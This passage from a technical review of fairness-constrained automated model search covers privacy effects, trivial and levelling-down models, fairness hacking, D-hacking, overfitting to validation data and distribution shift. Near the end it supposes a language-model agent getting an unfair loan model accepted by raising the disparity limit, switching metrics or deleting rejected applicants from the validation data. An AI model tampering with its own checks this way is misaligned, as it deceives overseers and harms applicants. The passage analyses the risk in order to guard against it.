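Private training can make a model less fair, because both clipping and noise may affect small groups more. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 records in a batch belong to group A and 50 to group B. If each record contributes 0.1 toward a change in the model that helps only its own group, the contributions total 95 for group A and 5 for group B. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is small relative to group A's total but as large as group B's.

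Clipping can add to the problem. If the model fits group B badly, that group's gradients tend to be longer, which normally pushes training to correct the errors. If they have length 4 and group A's have length 1, group B accounts for 17% of the total gradient length in the batch. Clipping at C = 1 reduces this to 5%, so the model corrects its errors on group B more slowly. How much accuracy the group loses in the end depends on the data. If both groups need similar models, group B also benefits from what the model learns from group A.

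The usual remedies for bias are harder to apply under a privacy limit. Giving each record from group B 19 times the weight would balance the two groups, but clipping removes most of the effect if the software applies the weights first. If it applies them after clipping, one person can change the sum by 19 instead of 1, so the noise must be 19 times larger to keep the same ε. Sampling group B more often uses more of its members' privacy budget, because their records take part in more steps. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* adjusts both sampling and clipping to improve results for the worst-off group within a stated budget.

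Privacy also makes disparity harder to measure. Suppose the validation data contains 5,000 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the software adds Laplace noise to the number of approvals in each group. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 approvals, which shifts group A's approval rate by about 0.3 percentage points but group B's by 14. That error is too large to check whether a candidate model meets a disparity limit of 0.05 (5 points). At ε = 1, the error for group B falls to 1.4 points, which may be acceptable for one check but not for choosing among many close candidates.

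A search under both constraints should therefore measure disparity on privately trained candidates, at the ε that the final model will use. Settings that are fair without noise may not stay fair with it. Similarly, Papernot and Steinke note that the best activation function can change under private training. A minimum accuracy matters here too, because M5, the loan model that rejects everyone, does not depend on the records and so also satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.

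## Models that satisfy a fairness metric without treating people better

M5 rejects everyone, so it has zero disparity on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Approving everyone would also give zero disparity, and so would approving 30% of applicants at random, on average. These metrics compare rates between groups but don't specify how high the rates should be.

### How a search arrives at M5

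Excluding dummy classifiers from the search space does not rule out M5, because the extreme regularisation described earlier also produces a model that gives everyone the same answer. A logistic regression regularised this heavily predicts the average repayment rate for everyone, assuming the penalty does not apply to the constant term. For the five loan models that rate is 0.24, below a cut-off of 0.5, so the regularised model rejects everyone. Perrone and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks, and their random search on Adult found no acceptable model more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

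A weighted objective selects M5 when the weight on accuracy is low enough. M5 has no disparity, so it beats M4 if

w × 0.24 < w × 0.172 + (1 − w) × 0.03

This simplifies to 0.098w < 0.03, so M5 wins at any w below about 0.31. This threshold depends on the competing models. If M4's disparity were 0.06 instead of 0.03, M5 would win at any w below 0.47. Useless models are therefore most likely to win on datasets where gaps are hard to close.

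A lender can also reduce the disparity by rejecting more applicants from both groups, without rejecting everyone as M5 does. Suppose M1 approves 30% of group A and 12% of group B. If the lender then rejected 73% of the approved applicants at random, the rates would fall to 8.1% and 3.2%. The disparity would be 0.049, just inside a limit of 0.05, but people in group B would still have only 40% of group A's chance of a loan. A limit on the ratio of the two rates would detect this, because random rejection leaves the ratio at 0.40. For M5, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the software needs a separate rule.

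The remedy is to require a minimum level of usefulness as well as fairness, such as a minimum recall (true positive rate) in every group. M5 fails this requirement because its recall is zero. The lender has to decide what share of creditworthy applicants it must approve, and the search may find no candidate that meets both limits.

### The Coimbra experiment

In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia of the University of Coimbra tried to block the all-negative model through the score itself. Their system uses an evolutionary algorithm to build whole pipelines, including the choice of which records and columns to train on. It minimises this score, with w = 0.8:

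score = w · ½ · [(1 − MCC) / 2 + (1 − recall)] + (1 − w) · ⅓ · [DPar + EOdds + ABROCA]

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures prediction quality from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. DPar and EOdds are the disparities for demographic parity and equalised odds. ABROCA compares how well the model separates positive from negative cases in different groups, across all possible cut-offs. The system measures the last three between groups defined by combinations of protected attributes, such as age, race and sex.

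An all-negative model has a recall of 0 and, by convention, an MCC of 0, so it scores only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 even with perfect fairness. Whether this penalty is large enough depends on the weight w. On the credit-card data described below, the all-negative model would have outscored the average model from an ordinary search at any w below about 0.72.

Simões and Correia compared this score with a baseline that used only the score's performance component. They ran both on Adult, the Portuguese bank-marketing data, and records of 30,000 credit-card customers, where the task is to predict who will default. Each search had 30 minutes. Five splits of the data and 30 random seeds gave 150 solutions for each setup on each dataset. The table shows the average change on test data when the search included fairness.

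| Measure | Adult | Credit card | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic-parity disparity | −4.2% | −30.3% | −28.5% |
| Equalised-odds disparity | −1.4% | −25.6% | −13.3% |
| ABROCA | +7.6% | −3.8% | +5.1% |
| MCC | −3.8% | −20.4% | −11.8% |
| Recall | −4.9% | −28.6% | −19.0% |

The paper's headline figures are a 14.5% average improvement in fairness and a 9.4% fall in performance. A plain average of its published changes, which include two further performance measures, gives a 10.5% improvement in fairness and a slightly larger fall in performance of 11.5%.

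On the credit-card data, recall (the share of defaulters caught) fell from 0.37 with the baseline to 0.26 with the fairness-aware search. The score ruled out a model that flags nobody but still allowed this large drop in recall. Both disparities fell by roughly the same proportion as recall, which is what would happen if the models flagged fewer people in every group. The published results don't include flagging rates by group, so they cannot confirm this. Rebalanced training data is a less likely explanation, because the smallest groups kept almost exactly their original share of the data even though the fairness-aware search used about a third fewer records than the baseline.

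ABROCA got worse on two of the three datasets. On Adult, the equalised-odds disparity fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, close to its maximum of 1. It stayed this high partly because some groups are very small. Adult has roughly 50 high earners in the rarest protected category, or about ten in each test set before age and sex divide them further. In a group that small, one or two predictions can move the true positive rate from 0 to 1.

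The baseline's models even did better on the fairness-aware score, which the other search was minimising. The score is a weighted sum, so its average can be calculated from the average metrics. On the credit-card test data, that average is about 0.52 for the baseline and 0.55 for the fairness-aware search (lower is better), and the baseline also did better on the other two datasets. The fairness-aware search probably chose some models whose small gaps on validation data were partly due to luck.

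A higher w would protect recall but give fairness less weight. Requiring a minimum recall would be more reliable, since the search could no longer select a model below it, but the disparities would probably fall by less.

### Levelling down

Equalising rates can leave people worse off even when the model is not trivial. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe "levelling down", in which a system reaches equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Its developers can refer more Black patients for checks, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, they can close the remaining gap only by referring fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients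 undiagnosed without benefiting any Black patients.

A search tends to level down because this loses the least accuracy. Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying is p. Rejecting someone the model would have approved adds 2p − 1 expected errors, and approving someone it would have rejected adds 1 − 2p. Both amounts are close to zero when p is near the cut-off of 0.5, and they grow as p moves away from it. If applicants are spread evenly around the cut-off, moving a group's approval rate by x points adds expected errors in proportion to x². To close M1's gap of 18 points, raising group B's rate by 18 points adds 18² = 324 units of error, while raising it by 9 points and lowering the other group's by 9 adds 2 × 9² = 162.

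| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Disparity | Accuracy cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 30% | 12% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Equal rates, at the lowest cost | 21% | 21% | 0 | 162 |
| At least 21% in every group | 30% | 21% | 0.09 | 81 |
| At least 30% in every group | 30% | 30% | 0 | 324 |

If the lender can make only a fixed number of loans, rejecting someone in group A frees a loan for someone in group B, and the objection does not apply. Otherwise, group A loses loans in the second row, while group B gets nothing it would not also have in the third row.

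Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that moving both groups is optimal when a model's probabilities are accurate for each group. A search with a fairness threshold tries many design changes and keeps the most accurate model under a disparity limit, and Mittelstadt and colleagues add that anyone who does this will probably level down too.

They also found the pattern when they ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, on the Adult dataset with deeper decision trees than the original used. For all three metrics they enforced, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. They cite a review by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for image recognition improved equal opportunity but lowered average recall for every group. Reporting only the disparity hides such losses because it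 reduces two rates to one number. Publishing each group's rate reveals them and takes almost no extra work.

Equal rates can also hide bad choices within a group. For example, a lender might approve unqualified applicants to equalize approval rates across groups. Weerts and colleagues think such extreme solutions are unlikely to reach the Pareto front of an automated search, but warn that subtler versions are hard to detect.

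Strict egalitarians defend levelling down because they hold that equality is good in itself, so a more equal outcome is better in at least one respect even if nobody gains. Kuppler and colleagues apply this view to prediction errors, arguing that there is no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of error than others. But most egalitarian philosophers also value people's welfare, which gives them a reason to prefer improving outcomes for the worse-off group.

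A second defence is that some advantages should never have existed. American colleges have historically spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to spend that much on everyone, so fairness may require cutting the men's budgets. A third is that levelling down can work as a protest. During a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the state's marriage law. A developer could similarly withhold a model's best performance from the majority until the model worked for everyone.

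Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that these arguments can succeed in particular cases. They reply that each argument depends on a goal outside the model, such as ending an unjust privilege, and that people who enforce fairness metrics rarely state such a goal or check whether the model serves it. Accurate cancer screening is also not a privilege that one group holds at another's expense. On this view, levelling down needs a case-specific reason, which an automated search cannot provide.

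They propose a minimum rate for every group, for example a recall of at least 0.7 or an approval rate of at least 21%. Lowering group A's rate then does nothing to satisfy the constraint. On Adult, raising the minimum increased women's rate of favourable predictions until it matched men's, without reducing the men's rate. Reaching full equality this way reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. A lower minimum, which gave women the same rate as ordinary parity would, reduced accuracy less. These results come from the training data, which the researchers used to keep the plots clear.

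A search can set a minimum for the lowest group's rate like any other threshold constraint, but this has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. The third row of the table has a disparity of 0.09, so it would fail a limit of 0.05 even though neither group does worse than under equal rates. Raising approval rates can also hurt the people it is meant to help if the extra borrowers default. A minimum on recall partly avoids this because recall counts only applicants who would repay.

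### Fair to each group, unfair to their combinations

A model can satisfy a fairness metric for race and for sex separately but still disadvantage people with a particular combination of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses as its main example a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the classifier approves half of each sex and half of each race. Demographic parity then holds exactly for both attributes, even though the classifier refuses every Black woman and every white man. If the true outcomes are unrelated to race and sex, equal opportunity also holds for both attributes.

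Ordinary methods can unintentionally produce milder versions of this problem. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that reweighting, adversarial debiasing and post-processing often satisfy fairness limits on single attributes while leaving substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

With two attributes, the software can check every combination, but ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024. Kearns and colleagues also consider groups defined by numerical attributes, of which there can be infinitely many. They cannot include every possible set of people, since any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore restrict the check to groups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define, and require for each group g

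share(g) · | FPR − FPR(g) | ≤ γ

FPR is the model's overall false positive rate, FPR(g) is its false positive rate within group g, and share(g) is the proportion of all records that belong to g and are truly negative.

Finding the group that a model treats worst is a prediction problem. If a second model can use the protected attributes to predict whom the first model will wrongly flag, the second model's rule describes a group that the first model treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as a learning problem with no known fast solution in the worst case, though ordinary regression often works in practice.

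Their remedy alternates between two programs. The auditor finds the group with the largest violation, and the learner then trains a new classifier with a penalty for errors that add to the violations found so far. The final model is a random mixture of all the classifiers, so it has the same problem of arbitrary individual decisions as the exponentiated-gradient reduction.

They tested the method by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. They treated 18 attributes, mainly related to race, as protected. Always predicting low crime gives an error of about 0.30. The method reached an error of about 0.12 at an unfairness of 0.025, and about 0.21 when the auditor could find no unfairness. Removing the remaining measured unfairness therefore raised the error by about nine percentage points. Training took thousands of rounds, and all the method's results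 were measured on the training data.

The limit is also weaker for small groups because it weights each group's difference from the average by the group's size. At γ = 0.025, a group whose share is 0.10 can have a false positive rate 25 percentage points away from the average, and a group whose share is below 0.025 has no protection. The weighting keeps the measure from reacting to chance differences among a handful of people. The Coimbra experiment gave every combination equal importance, however small, which made its equalised-odds disparity on Adult almost uninformative. A lender can set separate limits for the few combinations that matter most and collect enough records to measure them.

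### Choosing the metric that flatters the model

Trivial models, levelling down and neglected combinations can all arise without anyone meaning to misuse the search, because the software optimises whatever score it is given. People choose that score and how to present the finished model. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes the practice of making these choices after seeing the results, so that an unfair model looks fair. It compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

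One way to make a model look fair is to search through the metrics for a favorable one. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on the MEPS medical-spending data and measured its treatment of Black and white people in 12 ways. Eight metrics indicated a bias against Black people and four a bias against white people, so someone could pick a metric to support either claim. In a simulation, they made the algorithm's accuracy differ by 70 percentage points between two groups, but demographic parity and two other metrics still showed no bias.

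Such disagreement does not prove bad faith. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS risk tool gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Both claims can be true when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of hacking.

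The other form keeps one metric and searches through the attributes. If a model treats everyone alike, some of 1,000 random attributes will still show a gap by chance, and others will show none. Statisticians correct for this by widening the margin of error according to the number of attributes tested. In MEPS, the equal-opportunity gap for race was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Correcting for 134 attributes widened the interval to include zero. The correction prevents false alarms but can hide real gaps, and a company could exploit it by testing many irrelevant attributes alongside race.

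Even when the metric and the protected attribute are fixed, evaluators still have many choices. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, using 61,440 combinations of design choices. They then measured each model's equalised-odds disparity by race in 28 ways, varying whether they merged all minorities into one group, whether they left small groups out of the test, and which people they tested on, such as everyone or only residents of Los Angeles.

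For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest results were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and for 5.80% they covered the whole scale. One model with a typical amount of variation had a disparity of 0.638 under the standard evaluation and exactly 0 under another, even though its predictions were the same. Some of this spread presumably comes from very small groups, whose rates are unreliable, but someone who wants a model to look fair can report those rates just as easily.

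Simson and colleagues recommend a multiverse analysis, which reports the results for every reasonable combination of choices and shows which choices matter. In their study, the most influential choice was how to divide the records into training and test data, which few developers would think of as a fairness decision. It accounted for about 38% of the variation in disparity.

Training 61,440 models takes a lot of compute, but a random 1% of them identified the most important choices almost as well as the full set, though it was much less reliable for ranking the minor ones. Varying only the evaluation takes far less compute because it requires no new training. A multiverse analysis still depends on someone deciding which choices are reasonable, and it gives a dishonest developer more favourable results to pick from unless the whole distribution is published.

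Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing and justifying the metric and the protected attributes in advance, ideally in a public registration before training. For an automated search, the registration should also cover the threshold or weight, the test data and the number of searches. Otherwise a developer can run the search once for each available metric and report only the best result.

Developers who commit to a metric early may choose an unsuitable one because, as Weerts and colleagues rightly argue, people often learn which metric suits a problem only by working on it. Developers can still change the metric after registration if they report the reason and the result on the original metric.

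## Constraints met on validation data and missed on new data

A developer who registers one metric and one threshold, and keeps to both, can still end up with a model that exceeds the threshold on new data. The search estimates each candidate model's disparity from a limited number of validation records and compares that estimate with the threshold. Some estimates are too low by chance, and a search that tests many candidates tends to select models with such estimates.

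### How a model passes by luck

Suppose the validation data contains 2,000 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and a model approves about 25% of them. The standard error of the measured gap in approval rates, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.25 · 0.75 · (1/2,000 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.024

Most of this error comes from the smaller group. Even with unlimited records from group A, it would be 0.022.

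Suppose a model has a true gap of 0.08, meaning the gap across every possible applicant. With τ = 0.05, it passes only if the measured gap is at least 0.03 too low, which happens about 10% of the time. If the search tests 50 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The models that pass have an average measured gap of about 0.039, less than half the true gap, and the lender can't tell them from models that are truly within the limit using the validation data.

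The errors of real candidates are correlated, because the search measures them all on the same applicants and similar pipelines mostly make the same decisions. If each pair of the 50 models disagrees about 19% of applicants, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that at least one model passes falls to about 66%. If each pair disagrees about only 4%, the correlation is 0.9 and the chance is 28%, still nearly three times the chance for a single model. A search across many different algorithms is therefore more likely to find a model that passes by luck than a search that tunes a single algorithm.

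The search then returns the most accurate candidate that passed. Since narrowing the gap usually lowers accuracy somewhat, a model with a large true gap that passed by chance will often beat the models that are really fair. A fair model can also fail by chance. If M3's true gap is 0.048, it fails the 0.05 threshold on almost half of all validation sets of this size.

Selecting the candidate with the smallest measured gap understates its true gap, and this error grows slowly with the length of the search. Among independent candidates with the same true gap, the average understatement is 0.053 for 50 candidates and 0.077 for 1,000. More data reduces the error slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many records.

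### Evidence from real searches

If selection error matters in practice, results should get worse on test data, and by more when the search has more freedom. The figures in Neutatz and colleagues' study of Declarative Feature Selection fit this pattern. For the scenarios that ended in failure, they recorded how far each strategy's result was from meeting the limits on validation data and on test data. The distance was larger on test data for all 16 strategies. It grew by 0.01 with no feature selection, by 0.02 to 0.04 for strategies that only decide how many top-ranked columns to keep, and by 0.04 to 0.07 for those that pick individual columns. The researchers warn that flexible search risks overfitting. But the distance combines the shortfalls on every limit, so it does not isolate fairness, and it varied far more between scenarios than between validation and test data.

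A Pareto front can change on new data too. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned random forests on German Credit with random search, using 200 records for validation and 200 for testing. Some models on the validation front were dominated on the test data, so the researchers calculated two hypervolumes for the test data. For the optimistic one, they assumed that the user picks from the returned models that are still undominated, and for the pessimistic one, from the worst of the returned models.

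As the number of candidates rose from 200 to 500, the validation hypervolume rose from 0.643 to 0.656, while the pessimistic test hypervolume, which reflects an unlucky choice from the front, fell from 0.606 to 0.572. At 500 candidates, the pessimistic figure was 10% below the optimistic one. For a linear model, even the optimistic figure fell slightly over the same range.

The objectives in that experiment were precision and recall, and the researchers had not yet tested fairness. They chose German Credit partly because results on such a small dataset vary a lot. They point out that a model can also satisfy a constraint on validation data and violate it on test data. They cite Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, who dealt with this by scoring any final model that broke a constraint as if its error were 100%.

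*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) provides direct evidence about fairness limits. Its method, like the exponentiated-gradient reduction, alternates between training a model and adjusting the penalties for unfairness. The ordinary version uses all the training data for both steps, while theirs trains the model on one half and adjusts the penalties based on disparities in the other half. The table shows results on test data, averaged over 100 runs. "Excess" is the amount by which the model misses the limit it violates most.

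| Dataset | Excess, shared data | Excess, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | none | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.353 | 0.378 |
| Matching business listings | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.221 |

On the first three datasets, the ordinary version met every limit on its training data but missed at least one on the test data. Using separate data removed most or all of the excess, but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, partly because the model had only half as many records to learn from. Separate data did not help with the business listings, where the method had to satisfy 19 limits and missed at least one even in training. Cotter and colleagues deliberately used needlessly complex neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, so simpler models might show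 a smaller excess.

Cotter and colleagues also prove that with separate validation data, the amount by which a model is likely to exceed its limits on new data depends on the number of limits and the number of validation records, however complex the model is. An AutoML search already gets some of this benefit because it measures disparity on records that were not used to train the model. It loses part of the benefit by using those same records to choose among many candidates. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own method.

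The bank-fraud study by Cruz and colleagues found no such loss. Fairness was higher on test data than on validation data for all seven searches, which an easier test set could explain. Three of the searches serve as a baseline because they ignored fairness, so luck in measuring it could not have influenced their choices. Their fairness scores rose by 2.8 to 3.2 points, while the four searches that selected for fairness gained 3.1 to 6.1 points. If those four had mostly picked models that scored well on validation data by luck, they should have gained less than the other three.

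The amount of data probably explains the result. The dataset was large, and false positive rates depend only on legitimate applicants, who made up almost all of it. On the much smaller Donors Choose dataset, the fairness of the team's self-adjusting search did fall on test data.

### D-hacking

Developers can also select models that benefit from this kind of luck, either on purpose or without realising it. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, use "discrimination hacking", or D-hacking, to mean choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample when that fairness will not carry over to other people. Unlike fairness hacking, D-hacking can involve searching through models while the metric and the attribute stay fixed.

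Black and colleagues used the Fairlearn toolkit to train four types of model on Boston mortgage applications and German Credit, with the aim of reducing the demographic-parity disparity between men and women. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of each dataset into training and test data. The table shows the disparity in percentage points, first averaged over the ten splits and then for the single split that made logistic regression look best.

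| Model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, chosen split | German Credit, average | German Credit, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression was about twice as unfair as any other model on average, but someone who reported only the chosen split could present it as the fairest of the four. The German Credit averages differ by only about one point, so no model is clearly fairer than another. Judging by the accuracies, each German Credit test set probably had about 200 people, few enough for chance alone to produce gaps of several points.

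Ten splits are a small sample, but they show how misleading a single split can be. This fits the finding by Simson and colleagues that the division into training and test data affected measured disparity more than any other design choice.

D-hacking is possible because many models can be about equally accurate and still differ in other ways, which *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) calls model multiplicity. Multiplicity is also the best reason to search for a fairer model, since there may be one that is almost as accurate. But it is hard to tell whether a model is fairer in general or only measured as fairer on the validation data.

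*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily someone can adapt an automated pipeline to search among models with similar predictive performance for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. The paper is about explanations, but someone could use the same dishonest method to find a model with a small measured disparity. An honest search may run into the same problem, as the fairness-aware search in the 2026 Coimbra experiment probably did.

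### A stricter internal threshold

The simplest remedy is to make the search aim below the real limit. With the 2,000 and 400 validation records from the worked example, a lender that wants 95% confidence that a model's true gap is at most 0.05 has to subtract 1.645 standard errors:

0.05 − 1.645 · 0.0237 ≈ 0.011

The search then accepts only candidates with a measured gap of at most 0.011. This takes no extra data, but it rejects many good models. The table shows how often a model with a given true gap would pass.

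| Largest measured gap accepted | Records in A and B | True gap 0 | True gap 0.03 | True gap 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 and 400 | 96% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.011 | 2,000 and 400 | 36% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.0305 | 8,000 and 1,600 | 99% | 52% | below 0.1% |

With the smaller dataset, the stricter threshold rejects almost two-thirds of models that treat the groups exactly equally. With four times as much data, an internal threshold of 0.0305 gives the same 95% confidence, and nearly all of those models pass.

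The 95% confidence applies to one model chosen in advance, but a search chooses its model after seeing the results. A model with a true gap just over 0.05 has a 5% chance of passing, so among 50 independent models like this, at least one passes 92% of the time. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the lender would need 99.9% confidence for each candidate, which means subtracting 3.09 standard errors, or 0.073, from the limit. This is more than the limit itself, so even a model with a measured gap of zero would fail. To use an internal threshold of 0.03 with 99.9% confidence, the lender would need validation data on about 27,000 people from group A and 5,400 from group B. Correlated candidates need a smaller correction, but the lender would have to estimate the correlation.

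Cross-validation can estimate disparity more precisely from the same records. If the 2,400 validation records are a fifth of the data, the software can train each candidate five times, leaving out a different fifth each time, and measure disparity on all the left-out records. This cuts the standard error from 0.024 to about 0.011. It also takes about five times as long, and the result is an average over five models, which may differ from the model the lender finally uses. Black and colleagues recommend that cross-validation and confidence intervals become standard for fairness metrics, as they already are for accuracy.

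### A safety test that can return nothing

A lender can avoid the correction for many candidates by testing only one of them on data that the search has never used. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this into the learning algorithm. Their requirement, written for a disparity limit, is

P(the algorithm returns a model with disparity > τ) ≤ α

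The probability is over the random draw of the data, and the user chooses α, often 0.05. The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to pick a single candidate model that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on that model's disparity. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

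Any of the searches described so far could run in the first part, with thousands of candidates and any method of choosing among them. The safety test is run only on the winner, so the number of candidates doesn't weaken the guarantee. The search should still aim below the limit, because a winner that barely meets it will probably fail the test.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, using entrance exam results to predict whether a student's average grade would be above 3.0. They imposed five fairness definitions, one at a time, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, and ran 250 trials with varying amounts of data. Only their algorithms reliably satisfied all five definitions. Fairlearn and another established method each violated at least one. With little data, the new algorithms often returned no solution, but with a reasonable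 amount they found solutions without a significant loss of accuracy.

The amount of data required depends on how the test calculates its bound. Student's t-test assumes that averages follow a roughly normal curve, which is reasonable for large groups but not exactly true. With groups of 2,000 and 400 people in the safety data, it accepts a measured gap of up to about 0.011, as in the second row of the table, and usually returns no model. To accept a measured gap of 0.03, it needs groups of about 7,600 and 1,520. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the normality assumption, but its margin with groups of 2,000 and 400 is 0.067, which is larger than the allowed gap, so no model could pass. It needs groups of about 22,500 and 4,500 to accept a measured gap of 0.03.

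These figures are for demographic parity. Equal opportunity takes more data because it is measured only on people who would repay. If 24% of each group would repay, the groups shrink from 2,000 and 400 to 480 and 96. With true positive rates near 70%, the standard error is about 0.051, which is larger than the limit. The lender would need almost five times as many applicants to measure equal opportunity as precisely as demographic parity.

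A user who gets "No solution found" has an incentive to try again. If the lender changes the search space and tests another winner on the same safety data, there is a second chance that a model passes by luck. A lender that wants up to five attempts can allow a 1% risk in each, which makes the test stricter, or collect new safety data every time.

### Reserved test data

If the lender uses ordinary test data only once, after the search has finished, it gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's disparity. With 2,000 people in one group and 400 in the other, the 95% interval extends about 0.046 either side of the estimate, so a measured gap of 0.04 is consistent with a true gap anywhere from zero to nearly 0.09. A test of this size can expose a badly unfair model, but it can't confirm that a model with a measured gap of 0.04 meets a limit of 0.05.

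The final check on test data in Declarative Feature Selection is a sound precaution for a single strategy. It is weaker when a user runs several in parallel, because the test data then influences which model is chosen and is no longer independent. If five strategies each submit a model with a true gap of 0.08, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 0.05 threshold on test data of this size is about 40%. A user who runs several strategies should use validation data to pick one before looking at the test data.

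All these methods draw on the same scarce records. If group B has 2,000 members in the whole dataset, setting aside 400 for validation and 400 for a safety test leaves 1,200 for training. A lender with only 300 records from group B has no good way to divide them, and should probably collect more before it extends the search.

### When the applicants change

Every guarantee so far depends on future applicants coming from the same population as the data. They often do not, because a lender opens in a new region, keeps a model for years or changes how it records information. The approval gap can then change even if the model stays the same. The postcode model from the feature-selection section, which approves only people in the north of the city, has a gap of 0.60 when 80% of group A and 20% of group B live there. In a more segregated city, where 95% of group A and 5% of group B live in the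 north, the same model has a gap of 0.90.

Other changes affect the outcomes. The share of people who repay may fall in a recession, or a column that used to predict repayment may stop doing so. Black and colleagues also cite research on healthcare systems that became unfair because they changed the population they served, for example by reducing hospital admissions.

To measure the effect, they trained models to reduce the disparity between groups in one place and then applied them in another. For mortgages, the first place was Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and the second was a more rural part of the surrounding area. For predicting income from census data, the first was California and the second was Tennessee. The table shows disparities in percentage points.

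| Model | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

All eight disparities grew, and in both cases the model that looked fairest in the first location was not the fairest in the second. The random forest would have met a 5-point limit in Suffolk County but exceeded it in the rural area. On the mortgage data, every model became more accurate after the move, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have missed the larger disparities. Two moves are too few to establish a general rule. Ding and colleagues made many such comparisons between American states and found that fairness could change in either direction and was hard to predict.

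Researchers have developed training methods meant to keep a model fair when the population changes, but Black and colleagues note practical obstacles. Some methods require a complete causal model of the data, some need records from the new population, and others lose a lot of accuracy because they guard against too many possible changes. A simpler option for a lender that knows where it will use a model is to include data from each place in the validation and safety data and apply the limit to each place separately. This multiplies the number of records the lender needs, since each place has its own small groups.

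Black and colleagues also suggest that vendors who sell one model to many customers provide a tool for testing fairness on each customer's data. For regulated industries, they favour stress tests in which a regulator applies the model to a hypothetical population that the developer has not seen. The regulator would have to renew that population regularly, because developers who receive repeated results from a hidden dataset can gradually fit their models to it.

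After deployment, a lender can recalculate approval rates by group every month if it still records group membership. Equal opportunity is much harder to monitor. The lender learns who repays only among the people it approved, so it cannot count the applicants it wrongly refused. It could estimate that number by approving a small random sample of applicants the model would reject and accepting the losses from those who default.

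## Language-model agents that design and run the search

The checks described so far rely on the search being unable to alter them. Bayesian optimisation can change a tree depth or switch on a mitigation step, but the threshold τ, the validation records and the code that measures disparity lie outside its search space. A language-model agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. It can try anything its files and tools allow, which may include changing the checks unless someone builds a boundary to prevent it.

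Suppose a lender asks an agent for the most accurate model with a disparity of at most 0.05. M1 is the most accurate of the five loan models, but its disparity is 0.18, so a conventional search must reject it. An agent that can edit the project's files could get M1 accepted by raising the limit τ to 0.20, by switching to a metric on which M1 does better, or by removing many of group B's rejected applicants from the validation data. It could do this without intending to deceive, for example if it deleted incomplete records as routine cleaning and most of them belonged to rejected applicants from group B.

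### FairAgent step by step

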